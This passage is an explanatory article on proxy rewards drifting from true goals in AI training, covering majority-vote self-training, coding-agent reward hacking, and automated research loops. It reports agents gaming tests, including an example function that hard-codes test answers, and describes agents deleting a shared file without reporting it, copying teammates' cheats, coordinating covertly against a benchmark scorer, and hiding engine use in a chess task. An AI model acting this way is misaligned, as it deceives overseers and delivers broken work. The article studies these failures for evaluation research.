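Here β is the *shrinkage*, the fraction of the true-answer step that is missing from the vote's step. The *misdirection* is the length of the sideways part divided by the length of the true-answer step. If true answers would move the model 10 metres north and the vote moves it 9 metres north and 2 metres east, the shrinkage is 0.1 and the misdirection is 0.2. Shrinkage mostly slows training, while misdirection changes where the model ends up. After 20 steps, the vote's update had a shrinkage of only 0.02 but a misdirection of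 0.24, so it pointed about 14 degrees away from the true-answer step.

Misdirection stays small if the errors point in unrelated directions. Quadrupling the number of questions then roughly doubles the total error but, in a large batch, nearly quadruples the useful signal, because right labels share a direction. If a typical error is as large as a typical useful adjustment, the formula is

misdirection² = ε × [1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ]

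where ε is the fraction of questions with wrong labels, B is the number of questions in the batch, and ρₑ and ρ measure how well the errors and the useful adjustments line up with one another. Take ε = 0.3 and ρ = 0.02. If the errors are unrelated (ρₑ = 0), misdirection is 0.22 with 256 questions and 0.08 with 2,560. If they line up as well as the useful adjustments do (ρₑ = 0.02), it is 0.35 and 0.31, and no batch size will bring it below 0.30.

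Wilson and colleagues tested the prediction by corrupting true rewards. In one test, they flipped some at random. In another, they flipped about as many by a rule, taking rewards from the longest correct solutions and giving them to the shortest incorrect ones. With 30% flipped at random, a correct solution earns the reward 70% of the time and an incorrect one 30%. The average difference in reward falls from 1 to 0.4, so the expected update shrinks to 40% of its original length but keeps its direction. The table gives the estimated agreement in direction between the corrupted and uncorrupted updates, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle, and a negative number means the corrupted update points away from the uncorrupted one.

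| Rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1. Mistakes that followed a common rule reversed the direction of training, while random mistakes at the same rate did not change it.

The majority vote's errors behaved like random ones. On the same solutions, 7.5% of its rewards were wrong, but its agreement with the true direction was still 0.997. The self-certainty reward's agreement was lower, at 0.90, because a preference for confident answers pushes in the same direction on every question.

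Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that tolerance for wrong labels also depends on the model. They replaced some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers corrupted, but Llama models got worse once corruption reached 50%. In Llama's mathematics training, the reward rose almost identically at every level of corruption, so it could not be used to detect that most of the labels were wrong.

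Wilson and colleagues' results do not show that votes can replace true answers over a whole training run. After 20 steps, the most common answer among 64 attempts was right on 77.2% of the test problems with vote training and 84.5% with true answers, up from 74.7% before training. Doubling the batch did not close an earlier gap, so misdirection within single steps cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers trained only one model, for a small fraction of the 400 to 600 steps that came before the collapse on DAPO. The model's outputs became sharply more random after step 15. The gap between reward and accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15 with vote training but hardly changed with true answers.

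### How separate errors become a shared one

A model's errors can cancel out early in training, and the model can still collapse later if training gradually pushes those errors in the same direction. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) shows how this could happen, using a mathematical model in which each question has two possible answers. The choice between them depends on a setting specific to that question and a tendency shared by all questions, such as a bias toward the answer 0.

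At first, about half the questions lean each way, so their effects on the shared tendency cancel. But sampling is random, and eventually one side gets slightly more votes. The shared tendency shifts toward that side, which then gets more votes on other questions, and this shifts the tendency further. Meanwhile, the model becomes more certain of its separate answer to each question. Once it gives one answer more than about 79% of the time (for votes among three attempts), that question resists the shared shift.

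The outcome depends on which process is faster. With N questions, each question's own setting gets only 1/N of the training, but the shared tendency collects pushes from all of them. A larger set of questions therefore leaves the model undecided for longer and gives the shared tendency more time to grow. Collapse occurs above roughly

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

questions, where δ is the size of the initial random imbalance, λ is how strongly the shared tendency affects each answer, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. If the model initially gives its preferred answers 62% of the time, G is 0.51. With δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the critical number is about 900 questions, and doubling λ reduces it to about 220. If the model starts above 79% on every question, G is zero and a small imbalance never grows.

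This fits a finding by He and colleagues that more data made training with this reward less safe, although more data usually makes training safer. They trained the same model for 600 steps on between 32 and 16,384 problems. It remained stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Training on 32 problems on which nearly all the votes were wrong even improved its results on other problems.

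Ding also tested the explanation by training a small neural network on its own votes. Removing the shared tendency prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. The theory was worse at predicting which runs would collapse, because it underestimated the risk. A bonus for giving varied answers across the batch stopped the network from favouring one answer everywhere, but another shared pattern then became dominant and accuracy still suffered.

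Wilson and colleagues measured what may be an early sign of this process. The errors from different training steps were slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.40 for true answers. Over nine steps, the errors added up a little faster than unrelated errors would. The run ended too early to show whether this small shared component is what later grows into a collapse. Once a model answers 0 to everything, though, its errors are entirely shared, and a larger batch can no longer cancel them.

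### What agreement says about correctness

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why a vote can be wrong. A small sample may happen to miss the model's most common answer, or the most common answer may itself be wrong. More attempts help only with the sampling problem. For a question with two possible answers, the chance that m attempts miss the model's usual answer is at most

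e^(−2m(q − ½)²)

where q is how often the model gives that answer. If the model gives a wrong answer 70% of the time, a vote among 65 attempts will return that wrong answer more than 99% of the time. The vote would look just as decisive if the answer were right, and without outside information there is generally no way to tell the two cases apart.

Attempts by the same model share its misconceptions. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that the less a reward depends on independent evidence, the more vulnerable it becomes to such correlated errors.

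Before training, models tend to agree with themselves more on questions they get right. When Wang and colleagues sampled 32 attempts at each of 83 competition problems, the answers were almost unanimous on some problems and varied widely on others. Someone with limited time could sensibly check the problems with varied answers first. Training on agreement removes this difference between problems. In the earlier example with 100 questions, the model ends up about 99% consistent on all of them, including the 30 it gets wrong, so its consistency no longer helps anyone find those 30.

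A model can sometimes provide a better training signal by checking its answers in a separate step. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained models on a number puzzle where a sum that reaches a target is hard to find but easy to check, and had each model judge its own solutions. The judgements became less accurate around step 200, as the model found ways to exploit them, but then recovered while the real success rate kept rising. Because each model was still checking its own work, its judgements were not an outside measure. A separate program that does the arithmetic would provide one, as would a small set of problems with known answers kept out of training.

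By contrast, when a question has only one right answer, disagreement among a model's attempts proves that some are wrong, even without a checker. If the most common answer makes up half of the attempts, at least half must be wrong. Accuracy on the question can therefore be no higher than the share of attempts that give the most common answer. But high agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because a model that always answers 0 agrees with itself perfectly.

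## Coding agents: passing tests as a stand-in for working software

A computer can run the code a model writes and check the result, so there is no need to rely on agreement among the model's own answers. Programmers have long done this with automatic tests, which call a piece of code with a chosen input and compare the output with the expected one. Companies that build coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands, use such tests to train and evaluate them. During training, an agent might get a reward of 1 if its code passes all the tests for a task and 0 otherwise. Afterwards, a benchmark reports the share of new tasks on which the agent's code passes the tests.

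Automatic checks have helped coding agents improve very quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check solutions, to reinforcement learning, and notes that the method is harder to apply elsewhere. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. But even in coding, a benchmark can overstate progress if its tests leave out the same things as the tests used in training, because the score can rise without the agent improving at what both omit.

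### A late fee that passes its tests

Suppose a library asks two agents to write a function that calculates late fees. A reader owes 10p for each day a book is late, up to a maximum of £2, and nothing for a book returned early. The library supplies three tests, for books that are 0, 3 and 10 days late. The first agent writes:

```
def late_fee(days_late):
    return 10 * days_late
```

The second agent reads the tests and stores their answers:

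```
def late_fee(days_late):
    return {0: 0, 3: 30, 10: 100}.get(days_late, 0)
```

This function looks up the number of days in a list of three and charges nothing if it is not there.

| Days late | Correct fee | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tested) | 0p | 0p | 0p |
| 3 (tested) | 30p | 30p | 30p |
| 10 (tested) | 100p | 100p | 100p |
| 4 | 40p | 40p | 0p |
| 60 | 200p | 600p | 0p |
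| 5 days early | 0p | −50p | 0p |

Both functions pass every test and earn the full reward. The first agent tried to write a correct function but left out two of the library's rules, which the tests don't cover. The second agent exploited the tests, which is reward hacking.

The two failures need different remedies. If the library hides its tests, the second agent no longer knows which answers to store, but the first agent's function still passes. A test for a book 60 days late would catch the first agent's missing maximum, but if the second agent can read the new test, it can add a fourth entry to its list. An agent that can edit the test file could also change the expected answers.

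Cheating makes up a larger share of rewarded attempts as tasks get harder. Suppose an agent hard-codes the answers in 2% of its attempts at any task. If it solves a task properly in 10% of attempts, one in six rewarded attempts is a cheat. If it solves a harder task properly in only 1% of attempts, two thirds are cheats, and training mostly reinforces cheating.

Benchmark designers have to keep repairing their tasks. In January, METR (2026) removed 15 tasks from its own suite and changed 53 others, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to reward-hack.

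### Would a maintainer accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. An agent reads a description of the problem and changes the project's code, and an automated grader runs tests on the result. In real projects, the maintainers, the programmers responsible for the code, also review each proposed change before merging it into the main version.

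METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the problems. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated 68% as the highest rate a model could reasonably reach, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

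Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' benchmark scores were 24 percentage points higher on average than their adjusted acceptance rates, and 35 points higher than the unadjusted ones. The grader rarely rejected valid solutions. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid solution to only one of those problems.

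Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards, which makes the code harder to maintain. The tests missed the malfunctions in the first group and were not designed to detect the faults in the second. Many more of Claude Opus 4's changes passed the tests than those of its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted only a slightly larger share. The extra passes were still some progress, because the remaining complaints were mostly about code quality.

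METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually get comments and revise, and METR expects that better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and much stronger agents have appeared since, so the rejection rate may now be quite different. The evidence that acceptance improves more slowly than test scores is weak. The estimated difference was 9.6 percentage points a year, but it fell to 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

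An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used larger tasks and a stricter standard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 tasks, but METR counted a submission as finished only if its documentation, formatting, general quality and agent-written tests were also good enough. Working code often fell short on one of these.

Cognition, which makes a coding agent, has tried to build the maintainers' judgement into a benchmark called FrontierCode. According to AI Beat (2026), more than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours constructing tasks for it, including written criteria for whether they would merge a solution. These criteria cover much more than a set of tests.

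### More code, but few more releases

Companies face a similar problem when they measure programmers by how much code they write. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used every type of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, made 180% more commits, which are saved sets of changes to code. They worked on 50% more projects but released only 30% more software.

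A company that tracked only commits would see activity nearly triple and might expect nearly three times as much software. Comparing that increase with the 30% figure for releases slightly exaggerates the gap, however. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for unsupervised agents, because these agents cannot release software themselves. The 30% therefore seems to reflect only autocomplete and supervised agents, which together increased commits by 140%.

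The study does not attribute the gap to cheating or bad code. Its explanation is that people still have to review changes, test the product and decide what to release, and AI has not sped up that work as much. In the researchers' model, each stage of production combines material from the previous stage with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes. If both count equally, their estimate implies

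output = (½ · code⁻³ + ½ · human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

When code and human effort both equal 1, output is 1. Doubling the code without adding effort raises output to 1.21, and unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. The equal weights are a simplification, but any weights would produce a ceiling.

Even a small rise in releases means that the extra commits still brought some benefit, but it is less clear whether users benefited. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four app marketplaces combined, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data are not enough to tell which. The study also could not measure software that companies build for internal use.

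### Automated judges that believe the agent

Developers can reduce human review by having a second language model read the record of an agent's work and judge whether the agent succeeded. They also use such judges when no automatic test exists or when running one would be unsafe. For example, a company cannot check a customer-service agent by issuing the same refund again.

An automated judge can pass failed work because the agent describes it well. For example, if a booking fails but the agent ends with a polite confirmation, a judge that gives too much weight to the confirmation will pass the attempt. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, argue that passing a failed attempt is the most important error a judge can make. If a judge rejects a successful attempt, the developer loses a retry, but if it passes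 a failed one, the developer may release a broken agent.

The researchers tried to make the judge's judgments match real outcomes. They collected records of attempts at customer-service and shopping tasks, where a program had checked what the agent did. A language model judged some of these attempts against written criteria. An automated procedure then examined the model's mistakes, rewrote the criteria and kept the versions that led to the closest match with the true outcomes. Finally, the researchers stopped changing the criteria and tested them on new tasks, where the judge could read the agent's record but not the true outcome.

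On the customer-service tasks, the judge passed 11.5% of failed attempts, compared with 17.3% when it used general-purpose criteria. This one-third reduction amounts to only three attempts and could easily be chance. The judge's overall agreement with the true outcomes was not significantly better either.

The agent and the judge were also the same small model (7 billion parameters), so they may have shared misconceptions that better criteria could not remove. The researchers used the judge only to measure agents. Training agents with it would put its criteria under the same pressure as a reward model.

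### How often agents cheat

Recent tests show that some agents cheat far more than others. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. Its reward hacking test covers 20 models. The test gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which they cheated.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes cheating as tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report this. Someone who checked only the amount of free space would have thought the job had gone well.

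| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The estimates in the table are uncertain, so small differences mean little. For Claude Opus 5.5, for example, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be noise, which suggests that training agents on automatic checks does not inevitably make them cheat often. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

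The rates measure how often agents cheat in these scenarios, not in everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. A language model classified 6.0% of the complaints as reward hacking and 1.2% as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the complaints, and the percentages are shares of complaints, not of all agent tasks. The collection also leaves out cheating that users didn't notice.

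### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

Tests of single agents may underestimate how often agents cheat when they work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Newsroom America reports a rate of 4% for agents that had seen only legitimate work.

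An agent might reasonably take an accepted cheat as a sign that the shortcut is allowed. To test how much the verdict mattered, Vaid changed only the cheat's label. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labelled as accepted, but most also copied it when it was labelled as rejected. In a version where an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. So permission explains part of the copying, but agents also learn how to cheat from a rejected example.

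The cheating carried over to new problems. When agents started a different problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had previously seen an accepted cheat did so again, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record had also been empty. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

A team's score can rise quickly when a cheat spreads among its agents. tbreak describes 100 agents that shared a knowledge library while writing mathematical proofs. After they had legitimately solved 37 problems, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and the group used it to get fake proofs accepted for the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. On a progress chart, this would have looked like fast work. About 24% of the agents objected by checking the fake proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

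Agents have also shared such information outside planned experiments. Faisal reports that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive a cybersecurity benchmark's automatic scorer.

### When the instruction is unclear

Some apparent cheating may come from an ambiguous instruction. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model had to play chess against a strong program. The instructions said that the game would measure the model's "ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human, was available on the same computer. Astra used it in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report.

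Hoang pointed out that a model trained to use tools could sensibly count them as part of its ability. So he linked the words "your own ability" to a definition instructing the model to rely on its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition did not mention engines or forbid any tool. In five new games, Astra read the definition, never used the engine and lost every time.

Five games is a small sample. Astra would go five games without the engine about one time in twenty even if it still used it 45% of the time. But Hoang then tried shorter definitions, and Astra also never used the engine in ten games with each of the three that mentioned only reasoning. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" in the instructions reduced engine use to one game in ten. The exact word mattered, because a definition that said "Your own knowledge" left engine use at three games in ten.

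These results make it less likely that Astra knowingly broke a rule in the original games. They do not make the original score more accurate, because 19 wins out of 20 measured Stockfish's chess and not Astra's, however Astra understood the instruction. Brendan Long, replying to Hoang, pointed out that an experimenter can try dozens of phrasings and see which one works, but someone giving an agent a real task needs to know beforehand that it will do what they intended.

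Ambiguity doesn't explain all the cheating that researchers have found. The UK government's AI Security Institute counts behaviour as cheating only if a model goes outside the scope it was given or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. All five of the leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated by this standard, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time.

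In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) measured how effectively clearer instructions reduce cheating. He gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks with three sets of instructions and examined all 1,518 records. With the original instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some looked up published solutions, and others found the answers in the testing system's own files. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. They reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though the threat of failure may account for part of that drop. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one of the stricter sets of instructions. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the testing system, so a developer who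 monitored only web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

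## A training loop whose internal score stopped tracking its target

Coding agents can also run machine-learning experiments. An agent edits a training script, trains a model and keeps the change if the score went up, and it can repeat this unsupervised for weeks. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Amazon. Partway through its run, its internal score reached record highs while an external score barely moved, and the system then changed what it was searching for. Shi and colleagues see this as evidence that an automated system can detect that its own measure has become misleading. Silent divergence would be a much smaller problem if systems could do this from their internal scores alone.

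The system trained Nemotron, a 30-billion-parameter language model, for a public competition run by NVIDIA. All competitors started from the same model and trained it to solve logic puzzles, each with a hidden rule to work out. The puzzles came in several types, such as bit manipulation and algebraic equations. The system's external target was its score on the competition's public leaderboard.

### How the loop worked

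Each round had four steps:

1. Eight identical agents each copied the same workspace, which people had checked beforehand. It held the original model and the code for preparing data, training and evaluation. One agent kept the standard recipe, to show how much scores vary by chance. The other seven each tried a different kind of change, such as a new mix of training puzzles.
2. Each agent trained a model and recorded its development score, the result of an internal test on puzzles.
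3. A collector agent summarised the results, fetched the public leaderboard and compared the two scores.
4. A meta agent rewrote the search policy, which contains the instructions for the next round's agents.

The agents started each round from the original workspace with no memory of earlier rounds, so results were comparable across rounds. The meta agent could change the search policy but not the rules people had written for it. One rule made the leaderboard authoritative. Another required the meta agent to use the gap between the two scores to judge how far to trust the development score.

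### Record scores that did not transfer

| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting recipe) | 0.79 | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.03 |

In the first two rounds, the internal development score and the leaderboard score rose together, so it made sense to pursue a higher development score. In round 3, the agents raised it sharply, especially by improving the model's results on equation puzzles, its weakest type. The development score on these puzzles had long been stuck at about 0.65 and rose to 0.82, but the leaderboard score hardly changed.

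The system also tried the opposite, giving equation puzzles less weight, which lowered the internal score on them but not the leaderboard score. Since the leaderboard score barely changed either way, the system inferred that equation puzzles were not holding the model back. The next search policy was to look for changes that might lower the development score while raising the leaderboard score. Agents rebalanced the types of puzzle, chose between saved versions of a model using a reweighted score, and did not trust internal gains until an external test confirmed them.

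Shi and colleagues do not establish why the scores separated, but a difference in the mix of puzzles between the two tests could explain it. Suppose equation puzzles made up half of the internal test and a tenth of the leaderboard's. Raising accuracy on them from 0.65 to 0.82 would add 0.085 to the development score and only 0.017 to the leaderboard score, which is close to what happened in round 3. In that case, the model had improved at equations, and the internal test's only fault was giving them too much weight. Alternatively, the model may have learned quirks of the internal puzzles that did not occur on the leaderboard.

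NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* warns that repeated submissions could differ by a few points (a few hundredths on this scale), so the new policy's rise from 0.85 to 0.86 in round 4 could be chance. The evidence for divergence in round 3 is stronger, because the leaderboard score would have been about 0.93, eight points higher, if it had kept pace with the internal score.

### What the leaderboard contributed

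Without the leaderboard column, the table would show steady progress followed by a breakthrough in round 3. The sudden jump on one type of puzzle might have made a careful engineer suspicious, but a real advance would have looked the same. Both the warning and the decision to believe it came from outside the system, because people had written the rule that put the leaderboard first.

Without human help, the system diagnosed the gap, tracing it to one type of puzzle and testing that explanation in both directions, and then rewrote its policy. This is still useful, since an engineer would otherwise have had to do it. However, *Autonomous research at frontier scale*, A-EVO Lab's summary of its own work, stresses that this is a single unreplicated finding from one model and one benchmark.

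*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a different outcome at another Amazon team, whose loop had no external score to correct it. An agent worked on improving a system that sorts books into clusters, and was scored mainly on how similar the books in a cluster were. It raised this score by making more and smaller clusters, until many of the deeper ones held a single book and were useless for browsing. The agent did not identify the measure as a problem. People did, and they limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability. Even then, none of 15 runs met the targets for similarity, genre and cluster size together, which Chandran and colleagues attribute to a real conflict between the targets.

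### A legal model that stopped answering

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes training Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The researchers knew the right answers throughout but left them out of the reward, which favored citations, legal jargon and length. The average reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, but accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

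The model had mostly stopped giving answers. The share of responses with a properly formatted yes or no fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. When it did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, but it gave only about 35 answers, so it could still have been guessing. Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention and prove that never answering is an optimal policy if the reward doesn't depend on the answer and evasive responses are at least as long and ornate as those that commit to an answer.

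They acknowledge a more mundane explanation. The instructions put the answer on the last line, the software stopped every response after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the reward kept increasing with length beyond that limit. By the end of training, responses filled all 256 tokens, so the software may have cut off many responses before the model reached the answer. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would show whether this explanation is correct.

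Sahoo and Shenk propose four diagnostics for this kind of failure, two of which compare the proxy with the true reward. The first is a rolling correlation between the two over the most recent 128 responses. It measures whether responses with higher proxy scores also have higher true rewards, which here are +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. A value near 1 means they do, and a value near 0 means the proxy carries no information about correctness. The correlation ended at −0.02. With 128 responses, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.09, so this measure can miss a weak relation.

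The second diagnostic, the regret gap, compares how far the two rewards have risen since training began:

regret gap = rise in proxy − α × rise in true reward

α converts units of true reward into units of proxy reward. It is calculated from the first tenth of training, when the two supposedly move together. If α is 2 and the proxy has risen by 1.5, a rise of 0.75 in the true reward gives a gap of 0, but a rise of 0.1 gives a gap of 1.3. The final gap in the experiment was about 1.1. However, the calibration of α is doubtful because accuracy on a set of 84 questions had already fallen from 50% to 33% by step 45 of 476, within that first tenth.

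Both of these require the true reward, and a developer who has that can simply plot accuracy. Even the true reward can hide a collapse if its definition is too lenient about unanswered questions. Before training, the model answered 50% of questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, for an average reward of 0.10. Afterwards it answered 7.2% correctly and 3.7% incorrectly, for an average of 0.035. A graph of that average would have shown only a small decline, because not answering scores only slightly lower than guessing.

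The share of responses containing an answer would have been a better warning, and counting them takes no legal knowledge. Such a count, like the jump in KL distance when majority-vote training collapsed, can reveal a change without access to the correct answers. But it catches only failures that somebody thought to count. A third diagnostic, a score for how lawyerly a response looks, failed because it depended mostly on length, which the reward also encouraged, so it rose towards its maximum along with the proxy. The fourth, a check on the form of citations, was no better, since it passed all 12 case names found in one set of responses, including doubtful ones.

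### Normal dashboards, worse decisions

Operators of systems in daily use rarely have correct answers to check decisions against, and they often monitor response times and error rates instead. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a decision system that had to respond within 100 to 150 milliseconds. Under heavy load, it skipped a step that gathered extra information and used a simpler model. Response times and error rates stayed normal, but the decisions got worse. In another system, a service that supplied user profiles kept timing out, and the software filled in the missing data with old or default values. The logs recorded no failures, but wrong approvals rose for one group of requests.

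In a third case, a ranking system trained on clicks got more of them for weeks while user retention and trust declined. Only in this case did a model learn to exploit its proxy. In the first, engineers had built the system to protect response time even when other things suffered, a design that can cause a silent failure without any training. Finding these failures required comparing different teams' records, such as response times and the rate at which people overrode decisions. In Pandey's cases where the delay in discovery is known, it ranged from several days to several weeks.

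These accounts rest on Pandey's own observations, without production data that others could check. The paper's experiments use simulated records. In one, the share of incomplete responses from a tool rises from 4% to 58% while accuracy falls only from 0.87 to 0.84. Counting incomplete responses catches the problem early, but Pandey chose those numbers to imitate the failure. The simulation therefore supports this alarm as a way to catch the failure, but does not show how common the failure is.

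### Building an outside measure

The easiest outside measure is usually a set of examples withheld from the system. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, asked two coding agents to write software that identifies Quran verses in speech transcripts. At first, both agents had access to the evaluation examples. In all three of its runs, OpenAI's Codex wrote programs that stored answers to particular recordings, with 19 to 41 verse numbers in each. Anthropic's Claude Code stored none, and its error score was about ten times as high.

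When the researchers added a hidden test set, the memorisation disappeared. But they made three other changes at the same time, including no longer showing the agents the expected answers, so the hidden test set may not be the only cause. Codex's general method then did better than Claude Code's at finding and separating verses in the hidden recordings. The memorised answers had made it hard to see how good that method was.

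A hidden test uses examples that could have gone into training, and it misses any error in the label itself. Checking the hospital algorithm against new patients' bills would not have exposed its flaw, and favourable A/B tests did not stop the sycophantic ChatGPT update, because such checks measure the same thing as the proxy.

An average can also hide a failure that is already in the data. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) had an agent improve a model that predicts how much land burns in wildfires. One version scored 0.6774 overall and another 0.6767, a difference well within the noise. But the first had lost 0.086 on its score for northern forests, and the second only 0.004. A separate judge, using the same language model as the agent, looked at the regional results and rejected the higher-scoring version. Srinivasan and Paragiri argue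 that whoever is optimising a score is badly placed to notice that it is wrong. Their evidence is one clean run, and the judge could help only because somebody had measured the regions separately. Breaking a score down takes little work, but each part has fewer examples and therefore more noise, and somebody has to know which parts matter.

Delayed results are often closer to the goal. A platform can check months later whether users stayed, and a lender can check whether borrowers repaid. But the system keeps running in the meantime, and perhaps keeps training, and so much else may have changed by then that nobody can tell which update caused the problem. Delayed results can also be one-sided, as when a lender has records of defaults on loans it wrongly approved but no repayment records for applicants it wrongly refused.

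Experts can judge cases whose outcomes will never be known. The cases must be a random sample, because a review of complaints misses every failure that users did not notice. Suppose a system's decisions are normally 90% correct. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 85%, at the usual 5% significance level, the operator needs about 680 audited decisions from before the fall and 680 from after it. At 15 minutes per decision, each round takes 170 hours of expert time. Experts can also make the same errors as the proxy, as the hurried evaluators of approval-trained models did. Giving them more time, giving them access to original records and hiding the system's own score all make an audit more independent, though the first two also raise its cost.

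### How a check wears out

An outside measure becomes less reliable when its results guide what to try next. Each result reveals a little about the hidden examples, and with enough results an agent can fit them. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) limit this leakage by telling the agent only whether each new model beats the previous best, and by fixing in advance how many models it may submit.

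Their guarantee comes from counting. If the agent learns nothing else about the hidden examples, its final model can depend on them only through the pattern of yes and no answers. For N possible patterns and n hidden examples, the difference between the measured and true error rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

√[ln(2N/δ) / (2n)]

For one model tested once on 5,000 examples, N is 1, and the limit is 1.9 percentage points at 95% confidence. Suppose instead that the agent can submit up to 50 models and stops after seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall in about 14 million different patterns. Spreading the 5% risk over seven checkpoints gives a limit of 4.7 points for the last one. Reusing the examples therefore makes the limit about two and a half times looser, and getting back to 1.9 points would take roughly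 six times as many examples. The increase is moderate because the limit depends on N only through its logarithm.

In practice, agents overfitted to the hidden sets much less than in this worst case. When agents worked normally on eight tasks, Bertran and colleagues found little overfitting, and yes-or-no feedback led to results at least as good as full scores did. Overfitting increased when they gave agents the validation examples themselves, told them to maximise the score at all costs, and made some of the tasks easier to memorise. Under these conditions, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

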